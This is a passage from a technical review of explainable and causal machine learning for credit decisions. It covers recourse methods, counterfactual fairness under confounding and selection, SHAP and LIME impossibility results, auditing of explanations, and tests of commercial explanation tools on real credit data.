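They propose two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. The first replaces the single best-fitting equation for each variable with a probability distribution over many possible equations (a Gaussian process). It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and adds to the effect of the causes. This gives a range of possible results for each action. The method recommends the easiest action whose average result clears the approval threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

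The second method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It uses a neural network to estimate how an action would affect people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot influence, then recommends the least demanding action that works for this group on average, again with a margin. The choice between the methods depends partly on what the noise terms represent. An individual estimate makes sense if they represent lasting traits such as thrift, but the group estimate may be more appropriate if they represent conditions that may change before the next application.

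Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated loan population with seven variables, modelled on German credit records. The table shows the percentage of applicants whom the lender would approve after they followed the advice. The number in brackets is the size of the recommended change relative to the range of the features.

| Source of the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
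|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 (15.8) | 100 (11.0) | 100 (15.2) |
| Best-fitting linear equations | 19 (15.4) | 80 (11.0) | 94 (15.6) |
| Best-fitting flexible equations | 41 (15.6) | 87 (11.1) | 92 (15.1) |
| Distribution over equations | 100 (18.0) | 100 (11.7) | 100 (16.3) |
| Average over similar people | 94 (23.7) | 95 (12.0) | 100 (17.9) |

When the lender used logistic regression, advice based on the linear equations required almost as much change as the correct advice, yet 81 per cent of applicants would have been refused again. The smallest successful change takes an applicant just past the threshold, so even slightly underestimating the change needed can lead to a second refusal. The probabilistic methods did better largely because their advice required larger changes.

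The scores of 100 per cent are compatible with the impossibility proof. The proof shows that data cannot rule out a world in which the advice fails, but the simulated population was only one world, and the margins were large enough for the advice to work in it. Every method also received the correct graph, with no unmeasured confounders, so the test does not show how a wrong arrow in the graph would affect the scores.

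A wrong arrow in the causal graph could harm the lender too. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers advice that raises applicants' scores without making them more likely to repay, such as opening dummy card accounts. If many applicants follow it, the model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the advice stops working. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model, but it assumes that the lender knows the graph and the size of each effect. A lender that wrongly drew an arrow from the number of accounts to repayment would think that opening dummy accounts made applicants more likely to repay.

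### Confounding and counterfactual fairness

A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different. This comparison holds fixed everything the attribute does not affect, so the definition needs a causal model. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) measures how far a predictor that is fair under one causal model departs from fairness if that model omits a confounder.

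One example is predicting the first-year grades of US law students from their college grades and admission test scores. In the assumed model, race affects college grades and test scores, and college grades also affect test scores. Fitting the equations leaves two noise terms for each student: the part of her college grades that race does not explain, and the part of her test score that neither race nor college grades explain. A predictor that uses only these noise terms is counterfactually fair if the model is right.

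Suppose something unrecorded, such as the quality of a student's school, affects both college grades and test scores. The noise terms will then have some correlation p. For a chosen p, Kilbertus and colleagues refit the equations and use them to work out what each student's grades and scores would have been had her race been different. They give these figures to the original predictor, which still computes noise terms from the original equations. They measure unfairness as the average squared gap between its predictions for the real and the counterfactual student, which is zero when p is 0.

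On the law school data, unfairness rises noticeably as p moves away from 0, grows only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rises again. Negative correlations increase unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump may come from a small error in the fitted model and the late one from numerical instability, so the slow growth in the middle is probably the most informative part of the curve. They found a similar curve using a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff in the UK, where the task was to predict health from race and three measures of satisfaction. That model has three noise correlations, and unfairness may be greatest when not all of them are at the limit, so they used an optimisation algorithm to search for the worst case.

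In both datasets, they report that the fair predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because, for the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the outputs were from the fair predictor's outputs on real people, rather than how much the outputs would change if a person's race did. An ordinary predictor could score badly on this measure simply because it uses more information.

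### Selection into the data

The people in a dataset are rarely a random sample. For example, a bank has repayment records only for people who applied for a loan and received one. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that such selection can rule out the kind of causal model that counterfactual fairness usually relies on.

Such models generally assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute and that all the noise terms are independent. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, a property that normally requires a randomised trial. For law school applicants, ignorability means that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women who applied. But in the 1950s, most of those men would probably not have gone to college if they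 had been born female. Fawkes and colleagues also describe an applicant whose disability halves the time she can study each day. She is probably exceptional to have applied at all, but the model's version of her without the disability is an average applicant.

One proof shows that a model of this kind can give the right counterfactuals only if ignorability holds among the people in the dataset. Ignorability can hold if the dataset covers everyone or is a random sample. If inclusion depends on both the protected attribute and the other features, ignorability requires the effects of selection to cancel out exactly, an assumption that is hard to justify.

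An analyst can sometimes show that ignorability fails. The Adult dataset, which fairness researchers often use, contains people from the 1994 US census who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women are about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. If ignorability held, women with any given profile would have been about 2.1 times (1/0.475) as likely to be in the dataset had they been men. But women who meet the rules are certain to be included, so their probability of inclusion as men would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. The usual kind of causal model, which assumes ignorability, therefore cannot be right for this dataset, whatever the true causes are. Finding no impossible probabilities would not show that a model is right.

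Fawkes and colleagues also prove that a predictor which is counterfactually fair under such a model has the same distribution of outputs for each protected group in the data. They argue that when ignorability fails, the claim of counterfactual fairness means only that the predictor has this statistical property.

Kilbertus and colleagues vary the correlations among the features' noise terms, but they don't account for selection, which links those terms to the protected attribute. A predictor could therefore look robust at every value of p and still depend on incorrect counterfactuals. Both of Kilbertus and colleagues' examples concern race. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because they doubt that ignorability holds for it even in the whole population.

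### Too many arrows or too few

*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) proves how adding or removing arrows in a causal graph affects a search for root causes. It covers systems that develop faults, such as a group of online services that suddenly slows down. An analyst has data from before and after the fault and wants to know which variables' equations changed. The paper defines a graph's solution set as every group of variables whose changed equations could explain both datasets.

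If one causal graph contains all the arrows of another, every solution under the sparser graph is also a solution under the denser one. Links that represent unmeasured confounders count as arrows. The result holds because an extra arrow can have zero effect, so the denser graph can reproduce anything the sparser one can. The smallest explanation under the denser graph is therefore never larger than the smallest one under the sparser graph.

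In their example with variables W, X and Z, the fault changed W and X.

| Graph | Possible solutions |
|---|---|
| Too few arrows | {W, X, Z} |
| True graph | {W, X} and {W, X, Z} |
| Too many arrows | {W}, {W, X} and {W, X, Z} |

An analyst whose graph has too few arrows has to blame Z, which did not change, while extra arrows lead an analyst who picks the smallest explanation to miss X. With extra arrows, the true answer is still in the solution set, so any variable that appears in every solution (W in the example) did change. With missing arrows, the true answer may be absent, so even a variable that appears in every solution may not have changed. A graph with too few arrows may also have no solutions because it cannot reproduce the data.

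The theorem does not cover a reversed arrow. If income drives card use in one graph and card use drives income in the other, each graph has an arrow that the other lacks, so neither contains the other. Rahman and colleagues list arbitrary wrong graphs as a limitation. The theorem is also about which equations changed in a faulty system, so it does not show how much a feature's attribution would change in a credit model.

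The damage in the paper's experiments was smaller than the theorem allows. On 100 simulated datasets with strong confounding, the paper's method ranked all the true causes at the top in 88 and 84 per cent of cases in two runs with the correct graph. The figure was 84 per cent after adding 50 per cent more links, all false, and 87 per cent after deleting half of the confounding links. Deleting half of all links, including ordinary arrows, reduced it to 76 per cent, still above the best competing method's 65 per cent. The theorem describes what can happen with some distributions, whereas the experiments average over random ones, and many wrong arrows in a random graph do little harm.

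Rahman and colleagues also use a test by Pearl that can sometimes expose a missing arrow despite hidden confounding. Suppose a bank sends a budgeting letter to a random half of its borrowers and assumes that the letter affects repayment only through card use. Of the borrowers who don't get the letter, 70 per cent have high card use and default. Of those who do, 60 per cent have high card use and repay. If the assumption were true, at least 70 per cent of all borrowers would default if their card use were high, and at least 60 per cent would repay if it were high. Nobody can be in both groups, and the percentages add up to 130, so the letter must also affect repayment in some other way.

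### Graphs learned from the data

If nobody can supply a graph, an algorithm can try to learn one from the data. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases that match on other variables. It then searches for patterns that indicate the direction of the remaining links. For example, if illness and job loss are unrelated in general but related among people with the same card use, both probably affect card use. If the data include only income shortfall and card use, no such pattern can appear, so the algorithm can't determine which affects the other.

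Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, learn a causal graph with the PC algorithm and estimate the strength of each arrow by regression. They calculate do-based Shapley values from the graph, multiply each by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescale the results to add up to the model's output. They assume no hidden variables.

When the data don't determine the direction of an arrow, the regression step gives one possible effect for each candidate graph, and Ng and colleagues use the mean. For the effect of income shortfall on card use, the two candidate graphs would give 0.8 and 0, so the mean would be 0.4, which is wrong under either graph.

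In one simulation used to test Causal SHAP, smoking and stress cause both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee has no effect on risk. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee an attribution of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. For smoking, Causal SHAP gave 5.35 against a reference value of 5.22. But the reference came from running SHAP on only the features that directly cause the outcome, so the test favours methods that give coffee no attribution.

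That may be the wrong goal for an auditor. If a model uses coffee drinking to predict cancer, an attribution of 0 hides that use. It would also hide a credit model's reliance on the debt collectors' calls described earlier.

Ng and colleagues also tested the method on two medical datasets by adding features to a model in order of their attributions and measuring how well it predicted. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best competitor 0.8589. On data about colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Both gaps are far smaller than the variation between runs, roughly 0.02. Even good prediction would not show that the learned arrows were right.

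Martin and Haufe (2026) address a different error in *cc-Shapley*. In their example, diabetes and carbohydrates eaten before a blood glucose test both raise the reading. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are therefore less likely to have diabetes than those who ate nothing, so ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes. cc-Shapley sets the other features by intervention instead of conditioning on them, which gives breakfast an attribution of 0.

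The correction requires a causal graph, which Martin and Haufe say generally cannot be learned from observations alone. They note an exception when every effect is linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. In that case, the leftover noise is independent of the presumed cause only if the analyst has the causal direction right. They generated 3,000 linear models with this kind of noise and used an algorithm to learn the graphs. Corrections based on these graphs removed the false associations.

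The test was favourable because the simulated data met the algorithm's assumptions and had no hidden confounders. Card use in real bank files is unlikely to follow a bell curve, so the approach might help a lender, but only if the effects are close to linear and the records omit no confounder such as illness. The method also explains the real outcome, such as diabetes, rather than the output of a particular model.

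Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, allow for unmeasured confounders. They label images with features people can understand, such as wing shape, and learn a graph connecting these features to a model's output. The FCI algorithm then marks each connected feature as a cause of the output, as linked to it only by a hidden common cause, or as a possible cause. FCI assumes that causal effects do not cancel out exactly, and its guarantees hold only for very large samples.

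One test of FCI used 5,000 simulated images in which vertical bars and circles determined the correct answer, and circles also made rectangles more common. After a neural network was trained on the images, circles were left out of the list of features, as an auditor might do by mistake. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and rectangles as sharing a hidden cause with it. Both results were correct, and the second indicated that an important feature was missing from the list.

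Their tests on real images are harder to judge because nobody knows the true answers. For a network that classifies birds, the possible causes found most consistently across 50 resampled datasets included wing shape and wing pattern. For one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and infiltration. These findings are plausible, but Sani and colleagues say that they have no expertise in birds or lungs. If a credit model's inputs are already understandable, an auditor with query access can change them directly and has less need to learn this part of the graph.

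### Sensitivity analysis, bounds and claims that survive

Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their do-based attributions are sensitive to errors in the graph. One response is to calculate how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. Kilbertus and colleagues trace this idea back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. An analyst assumes a hidden confounder of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger confounders until the conclusion fails. Subject experts then judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

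In the card-use example, let p be the correlation between income shortfall and the noise term for card use. The overall correlation between income shortfall and card use in the records is 0.8, so the causal effect must be b = 0.8 − 0.6p/√(1 − p²), and the attributions are again 10b and 15 − 10b.

| Noise correlation p | Attribution to income shortfall | Attribution to card use |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
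| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.083 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 15 |

A noise correlation of only 0.083 would make the two reasons equal. Illness alone could plausibly produce a correlation that large, so a bank should not tell this applicant that low income was the main reason. The claim that card use counted against her is much safer, because its attribution stays positive unless p falls below about −0.76.

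The same formula gives bounds. If p lies between −0.05 and 0.05, income shortfall gets between 7.7 and 8.3 points and card use between 6.7 and 7.3, so their order is certain. If p lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the ranges are 6.1 to 9.9 and 5.1 to 8.9, and the order is unknown. Without a limit on p, there are no bounds. Someone has to choose the limit and cannot justify the choice from the records. Bounds on probabilities, such as the range of 50 to 100 per cent for a sufficiency score in the earlier lending example, are easier to obtain because a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

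A sensitivity analysis covers only the kind of error the analyst varies. This one keeps the arrow from income to card use and adds confounding. A reversed arrow and selection bias each need a separate calculation.

Another option is to list every plausible graph and report only what holds under all of them. Across the three graphs at the start of this section, card use gets between 7 and 15 points and income shortfall between 0 and 8. The bank can say that card use raised her score, but it cannot say whether income mattered. These conclusions are only as reliable as the list of graphs. If an analyst considers both directions of the arrow but never thinks of a confounder, agreement between the two graphs proves little. Given the root-cause theorem, it seems better to include doubtful arrows than to leave them out, although doing so allows fewer definite conclusions.

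Some advice remains correct even when the attributions are wrong. In the earlier recourse example, reducing card use to 1 gets the applicant approved under all three graphs, because card use is the program's only input. Reducing her income shortfall works only under the first graph.

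## Mathematical results on what an explanation reveals and whether it can be verified

Answering the model question does not require a causal graph of a borrower's finances. But an explanation of why she was refused answers it for only one input, and most uses of the explanation depend on other inputs. If she pays down her credit cards and applies again, the program will receive different numbers. She also needs to know how the program scores people who differ from her if she suspects discrimination.

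### Programs that an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) measure what a reader learns from an explanation by what it lets her rule out.

1. The reader starts with background knowledge, for example that the program is a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, ending in an output). Every program that fits this knowledge is a candidate.
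2. She learns her own score and discards the candidates that would have given her a different one. The candidates that remain form the set F_predict.
3. She receives the explanation and discards the candidates for which it would be wrong. The candidates that remain form the set F_explain.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it removes any candidate at all. This is a low bar, as the gradient of a decision tree shows. A program's gradient is the rate at which its output changes as each feature changes. A decision tree's output changes only at its cut-offs, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero at her own values can discard only the trees with a cut-off at exactly those values. Trees with a cut-off very close to them remain, and they can give any group of other applicants the same scores as the discarded trees.

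An informative explanation has to do more. Draw a random sample S of n other applicants and list the scores that each candidate would give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which F_predict allows a list of scores that F_explain does not:

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

If the explanation is uninformative, every combination of scores that was possible for the other applicants before she read it is still possible afterwards.

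In the card-use example, the program's score was ten times card use, and the applicant had card use of 1.5 and a score of 15. Suppose the bank tells her that the gradient is 10 for card use and 0 for income shortfall. If she knows that the score is a straight-line formula, she can work out the whole program. If she doesn't, the program could also be 15 + 0.001 × sin(10,000 × (card use − 1.5)). This formula gives her the same score and gradient, but it keeps every score within 0.001 of 15, so paying off her cards would change her score by at most 0.001. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that gradients are informative about straight-line programs but become completely uninformative if the program may deviate from a straight line by any amount, however small.

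### Simplicity conditions for each method

The same pattern holds for other methods, including anchors, which LIME's developers also introduced. An anchor is a rule such as "card use above 80 per cent and less than a year in the job". Its precision is the share of applicants meeting the rule who get the same decision as the person whose decision is being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the program could be | Informative if the reader knows that the program is |
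|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its steepness, or any polynomial | a function whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly, or a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP values | a tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100 per cent | a tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
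| Anchor, precision of 100 per cent | – | a tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree with a known maximum depth, or a function of known maximum steepness if the bank also gives the counterfactual's score |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Like gradients, an applicant's marginal SHAP values can leave other applicants' scores unrestricted, even though SHAP averages over the whole population. These SHAP values depend only on the program's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of a thousand other applicants and give them any scores without changing its outputs for those inputs. But a tree with three levels of questions has at most eight outputs. Matching many other applicants'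 scores takes all of them, and the SHAP values then restrict which combinations of scores are possible.

SHAP can also fail for simple programs when features are correlated. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, and programs whose output is constant on each square of a grid and averages zero. Marginal SHAP creates impossible applicants, whose two features differ. Changing the program's output for them changes the SHAP values but no real applicant's score, so the values give no information about real applicants.

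An anchor with 95 per cent precision has a similar weakness, because the reader doesn't know where the exceptions are, and any particular group of applicants could be among them. An anchor with perfect precision has no exceptions. The nearest counterfactual also gives a guarantee, which is that nobody closer to the applicant gets a different decision. However, counterfactual software usually searches for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, so its output belongs in the weaker row of the table.

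The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, although the proof for anchors requires that the rules not overlap.

These results use a strict standard, under which a reader may rule out only what is impossible. The reader therefore cannot rule out the sine formula above, although no bank would use it. Günther and colleagues leave for future work a version in which many explanations make some programs improbable rather than impossible. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it restricts the program in even a tiny region. For example, a program that adds up 300 trees of depth six is equivalent to one tree at most 1,800 levels deep. SHAP is therefore informative about it under the theorem, but the argument in the proof needs a sample of about 2¹⁸⁰⁰ applicants. A bank that published the depth of its trees alongside its SHAP values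 would meet the formal condition, but this might not help anyone.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

A borrower may want to know only whether lowering her card use would lower her risk score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used feature attributions cannot reliably answer even this question for many kinds of model, including neural networks of reasonable size.

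Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a program is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. If a program uses only one feature, through a function g, the two properties force the attribution to be

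φ = g(x) − E(g(X))

So the attribution depends on the program's output for this applicant and its average output, but not on its slope. Suppose card use is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent among applicants, and three risk programs use only this information. Each program's output follows a straight line from one value shown to the next.

| Card use | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
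| 0 | −50 | −70 | −60 |
| 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 85 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Average score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution at 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An applicant whose card use is at 90 per cent gets an attribution of 40 from all three programs. If she reduces her card use to 85 per cent, her risk score falls under program A, rises under B and stays the same under C.

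In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise choose any behaviour they like near the applicant, then adjust the program far away from her until the average produces the attribution they want. This requires a type of program flexible enough to combine the two parts, and some comparison data from outside the area close to her. They treat the user's task as a test between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". For any rule that uses only the attribution, the worst-case success rates on rising and falling programs add up to at most 100 per cent, a total that tossing a coin also achieves, with 50 per cent on each.

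Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine a simple family of programs, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 per cent of these programs when the input is 1 and the comparison population is suitably chosen.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approvals. They compared the attributions with the effect of changing a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

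This result may be partly due to how the researchers read the attributions. Their test of direction treated a higher attribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. That rule fails even for a linear model, where an applicant with below-average card use gets a negative attribution although raising her card use would raise her score. Other researchers have read attributions this way, so the test is relevant to practice, but a user who also checked whether the feature's value was above or below average might do better. The theorem avoids this weakness because it holds for any rule for reading the attribution.

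Gradients are an exception to the theorem because they correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. This is compatible with the negative result of Günther and colleagues, because the change may have to be far smaller than the difference between any two applicants, as in the sine example, and the reader cannot tell when this is so.

Anyone who can query the program can instead change the feature and check whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the output never changes faster than the inputs. Detecting whether a 5 per cent change in ten features can change the output by more than 1 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90 per cent. By the same formula, a single feature takes about five queries. The limit on how fast the output changes is also a simplicity condition, but the theorem's negative result for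 SHAP still holds for programs that satisfy it.

LIME and SHAP also query the program many times to produce their explanations. *The Query Channel* (2026) estimates the fewest queries any method would need to reliably identify the features that matter. Procedures modelled on LIME and on KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, needed more queries than this minimum.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

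So far we have assumed that the bank computes its explanations honestly. It might prefer not to, because an accurate explanation could help a refused applicant prove discrimination. Applicants could respond by pooling the decisions and explanations they received and looking for contradictions.

Two people with the same explanation but different decisions would be a simple contradiction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call the absence of such contradictions consistency. They prove that SHAP is always perfectly consistent, because complete attributions determine the applicant's output. However, invented attributions would also be consistent if the bank made them add up correctly. If every applicant receives a different explanation, there are also no matching pairs to compare.

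Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, analyse a stronger check. They treat an explanation as a region R around the applicant together with a simple rule g that should reproduce the decisions of the program f inside that region. Three quantities describe it:

- Local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the program disagree: Pr(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R).
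- Local mass is the share of all people who fall in the region: Pr(x′ in R).
- Locality, written λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the bank could give.

Suppose a letter states that the bank refuses people with card use above 80 per cent and less than a year in the job. If 5 per cent of applicants fit this description and the program approves a tenth of them, the local mass is 0.05 and the local loss is 0.1. An explanation whose region contained only the applicant would have a local loss of zero but would be worthless.

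The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and cannot submit inputs of her own. She chooses a limit γ and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss reaches it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's method splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations given to the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases it needs is at most

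1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the relative error she accepts in the limit, and ε₂ is the error she accepts in the estimated share. With a limit of 10 per cent, ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the algorithm checks about 134,000 explanations and needs about 56,000 other applicants inside each region. If every region holds a tenth of the population, a sample of roughly 700,000 could be enough.

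Regions can easily be much smaller than that. Suppose an explanation covers half the range of each of 20 independent features, and each of those halves contains half of all applicants. A random applicant then falls inside the region with probability (½)²⁰, or about one in a million, so collecting 56,000 applicants from the region would require sampling almost 60 billion. With three features instead of 20, one applicant in eight would fall inside. The region can also contain more applicants if the features are related. If all 20 moved together, it could contain half the population.

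Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there is some program and some set of explanations for which it fails at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This is mainly because the auditor sees too few people in each region. Suppose she sees one person per region and counts an explanation as bad if it is wrong for at least 15 per cent of its region. At Bank A, half of the explanations are always right and the rest are wrong for 20 per cent of people. At Bank B, every explanation is wrong for 10 per cent. Half of Bank A's explanations are bad and none of Bank B's are, but one check in ten fails at both banks. With two people per region, she could start to tell the banks apart, because both checks in a region would fail twice as often at Bank A. The proof constructs examples that remain indistinguishable even with more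 people per region.

It may not be possible to make the regions larger without making the explanations wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which people lie on three concentric spheres and the program treats people on the middle sphere differently from everyone else. Suppose a linear rule is used to explain the decision for a person on the outer sphere, and the rule applies within a ball around her. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all people, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

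Locality depends on the single smallest region, which may be unrepresentative. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how much data it takes to estimate the average decision in the region around each person, with the error averaged over everyone. Auditing anchors is one case of this problem. The data required depend largely on how many people there are whose regions do not contain one another, so a few tiny regions need not make the audit impractical, but many small, separate ones will. Estimation can be hard even for someone who knows the program completely, because the average decision in a region also depends on who applies.

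The verification bounds do not apply to SHAP, which provides neither a region nor a rule that is supposed to hold inside it. The bounds therefore do not settle whether anyone can verify SHAP values from other people's cases. An explanation that passes the check could also still be untrustworthy, since a bank's explanation could closely match its program's decisions and mislead people in some other way.

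Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. This seems too strong for programs with few features, where they describe anchors as auditable. Their recommendation that auditors get more access to the model is better supported. An auditor who can submit her own inputs doesn't have to wait for a one-in-a-million applicant, and such queries have succeeded in an experiment with planted flaws.

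### Auditors who choose their own questions

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the auditor this freedom and also assumes that the explanations are true. The auditor uses them to check whether changing one feature, such as sex, can ever change a decision. Without explanations, she can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If at least 1 per cent of such pairs receive different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does.

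One query that returns the nearest counterfactual is enough if she knows that the program compares a weighted sum with a threshold. In the card-use example with an approval limit of 10, the nearest approved input has lower card use but the same income shortfall, so she can infer that the weight on income is zero. If the program also gave income a weight of 5, the nearest approved input would differ in both features.

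Other explanations help less in the worst case. An anchor can be true but cover only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already predict, so the worst-case number of queries is about the same as without it. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor may have to explore the whole tree before finding the feature, so the worst-case number of queries grows with the number of nodes (questions and end points).

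Audits needed far fewer queries on average than in the worst case. Yadav and colleagues trained trees on three public datasets and ran their auditor 1,000 times on each tree. The table gives the average number of queries for some of the trees.

| Dataset | Tree depth | Nodes | Queries using paths | Queries using random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
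| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Typical anchors also helped. On the income data, the auditor estimated a linear program's weights more accurately with them than without anchors, using less than half as many queries.

All of these trees used the feature in question, so the experiment shows how quickly an auditor finds a dependence that exists. Proving that a tree never uses the feature could still require exploring the whole tree.

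These results don't contradict the bounds of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg. Their auditor distrusts the explanations, takes whatever cases arrive and knows nothing about the type of program, while the XAudit auditor trusts the explanations, chooses its queries and knows the type of program. Trust makes a large difference. Yadav and colleagues note that if the bank answers every query from a different program, no number of queries will reveal it. If the decisions are real but the anchors may be false, the auditor can sample inputs inside an anchor and measure its precision. By their formula, measuring it to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 740 queries, and to within 1 point about 18,000. They therefore recommend that when the bank is likely to lie, the auditor ignore the explanations and test random pairs. A supposed nearest counterfactual is harder to check,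 because the auditor has to show that no closer input gets a different decision.

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the bank publishes a coded commitment that fixes its program without revealing it. With each decision, the bank sends a mathematical proof that it used that program and the agreed procedure to compute the decision and the LIME explanation. For neural networks trained on three standard datasets, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. This would stop a bank from using a harmless program to explain the decisions of a discriminatory one, but it wouldn't make LIME's weights a better guide to how the program treats other applicants.

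## Tests of commercial explanation tools on real credit data

Theorems about explanations mostly concern worst cases, and a lender's model may be far from one. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools sold to lenders, using models trained on real credit records. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that researches financial technology, ran the study with professors at Stanford's business school and published updated results in July 2023. The researchers knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools in consumer lending.

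### Data, models and tools

The records came from one of the three national US credit bureaus and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained models to predict serious default on any card within two years of opening a new one. The study's simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. Its complex models, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model (which adds up the outputs of many decision trees), used all 652.

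Seven companies took part in the wider project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five companies supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Six of these nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. The published results do not name the companies, so a lender cannot use the results to choose a vendor.

The researchers simulated the lending decisions, counting applicants as refused if the XGBoost model estimated their risk of default at above 10 per cent. They drew 3,000 of these refused applicants at random. The tools then listed four features as the reasons for each refusal, about as many as a US adverse action notice normally gives.

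### The neighbour test

For each refused applicant, the researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values for the four named features and checked whether the model would refuse them too. If the four features account for the refusal, the model should refuse almost all of these similar applicants. For comparison, the researchers also matched applicants on four features chosen at random.

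On the complex models, the four tools that ranked features by their signed SHAP values did best. These models approved only 4 per cent of the neighbours those tools produced, compared with 28 per cent for LIME and 33 per cent for random features. The worst LIME tool, at 42 per cent, did worse than random choice.

This test uses observations of applicants and doesn't change any of their features. People who match on four features also tend to be similar in other ways, so a feature that the model ignores could do well on the test if it usually accompanies one that the model uses. The 4 per cent is also an average over 3,000 refusals, so every explanation might fail for one matching applicant in 25, or a few explanations might fail for nearly all of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor faced the same ambiguity when she saw too few people in each region.

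### The perturbation test

The researchers also changed the four named features and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They moved each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, within the range found in the data. They flipped yes-or-no features and gave features with several categories a random new one, so some changes could make the applicant look worse. A stricter version that allowed only favourable changes gave similar results.

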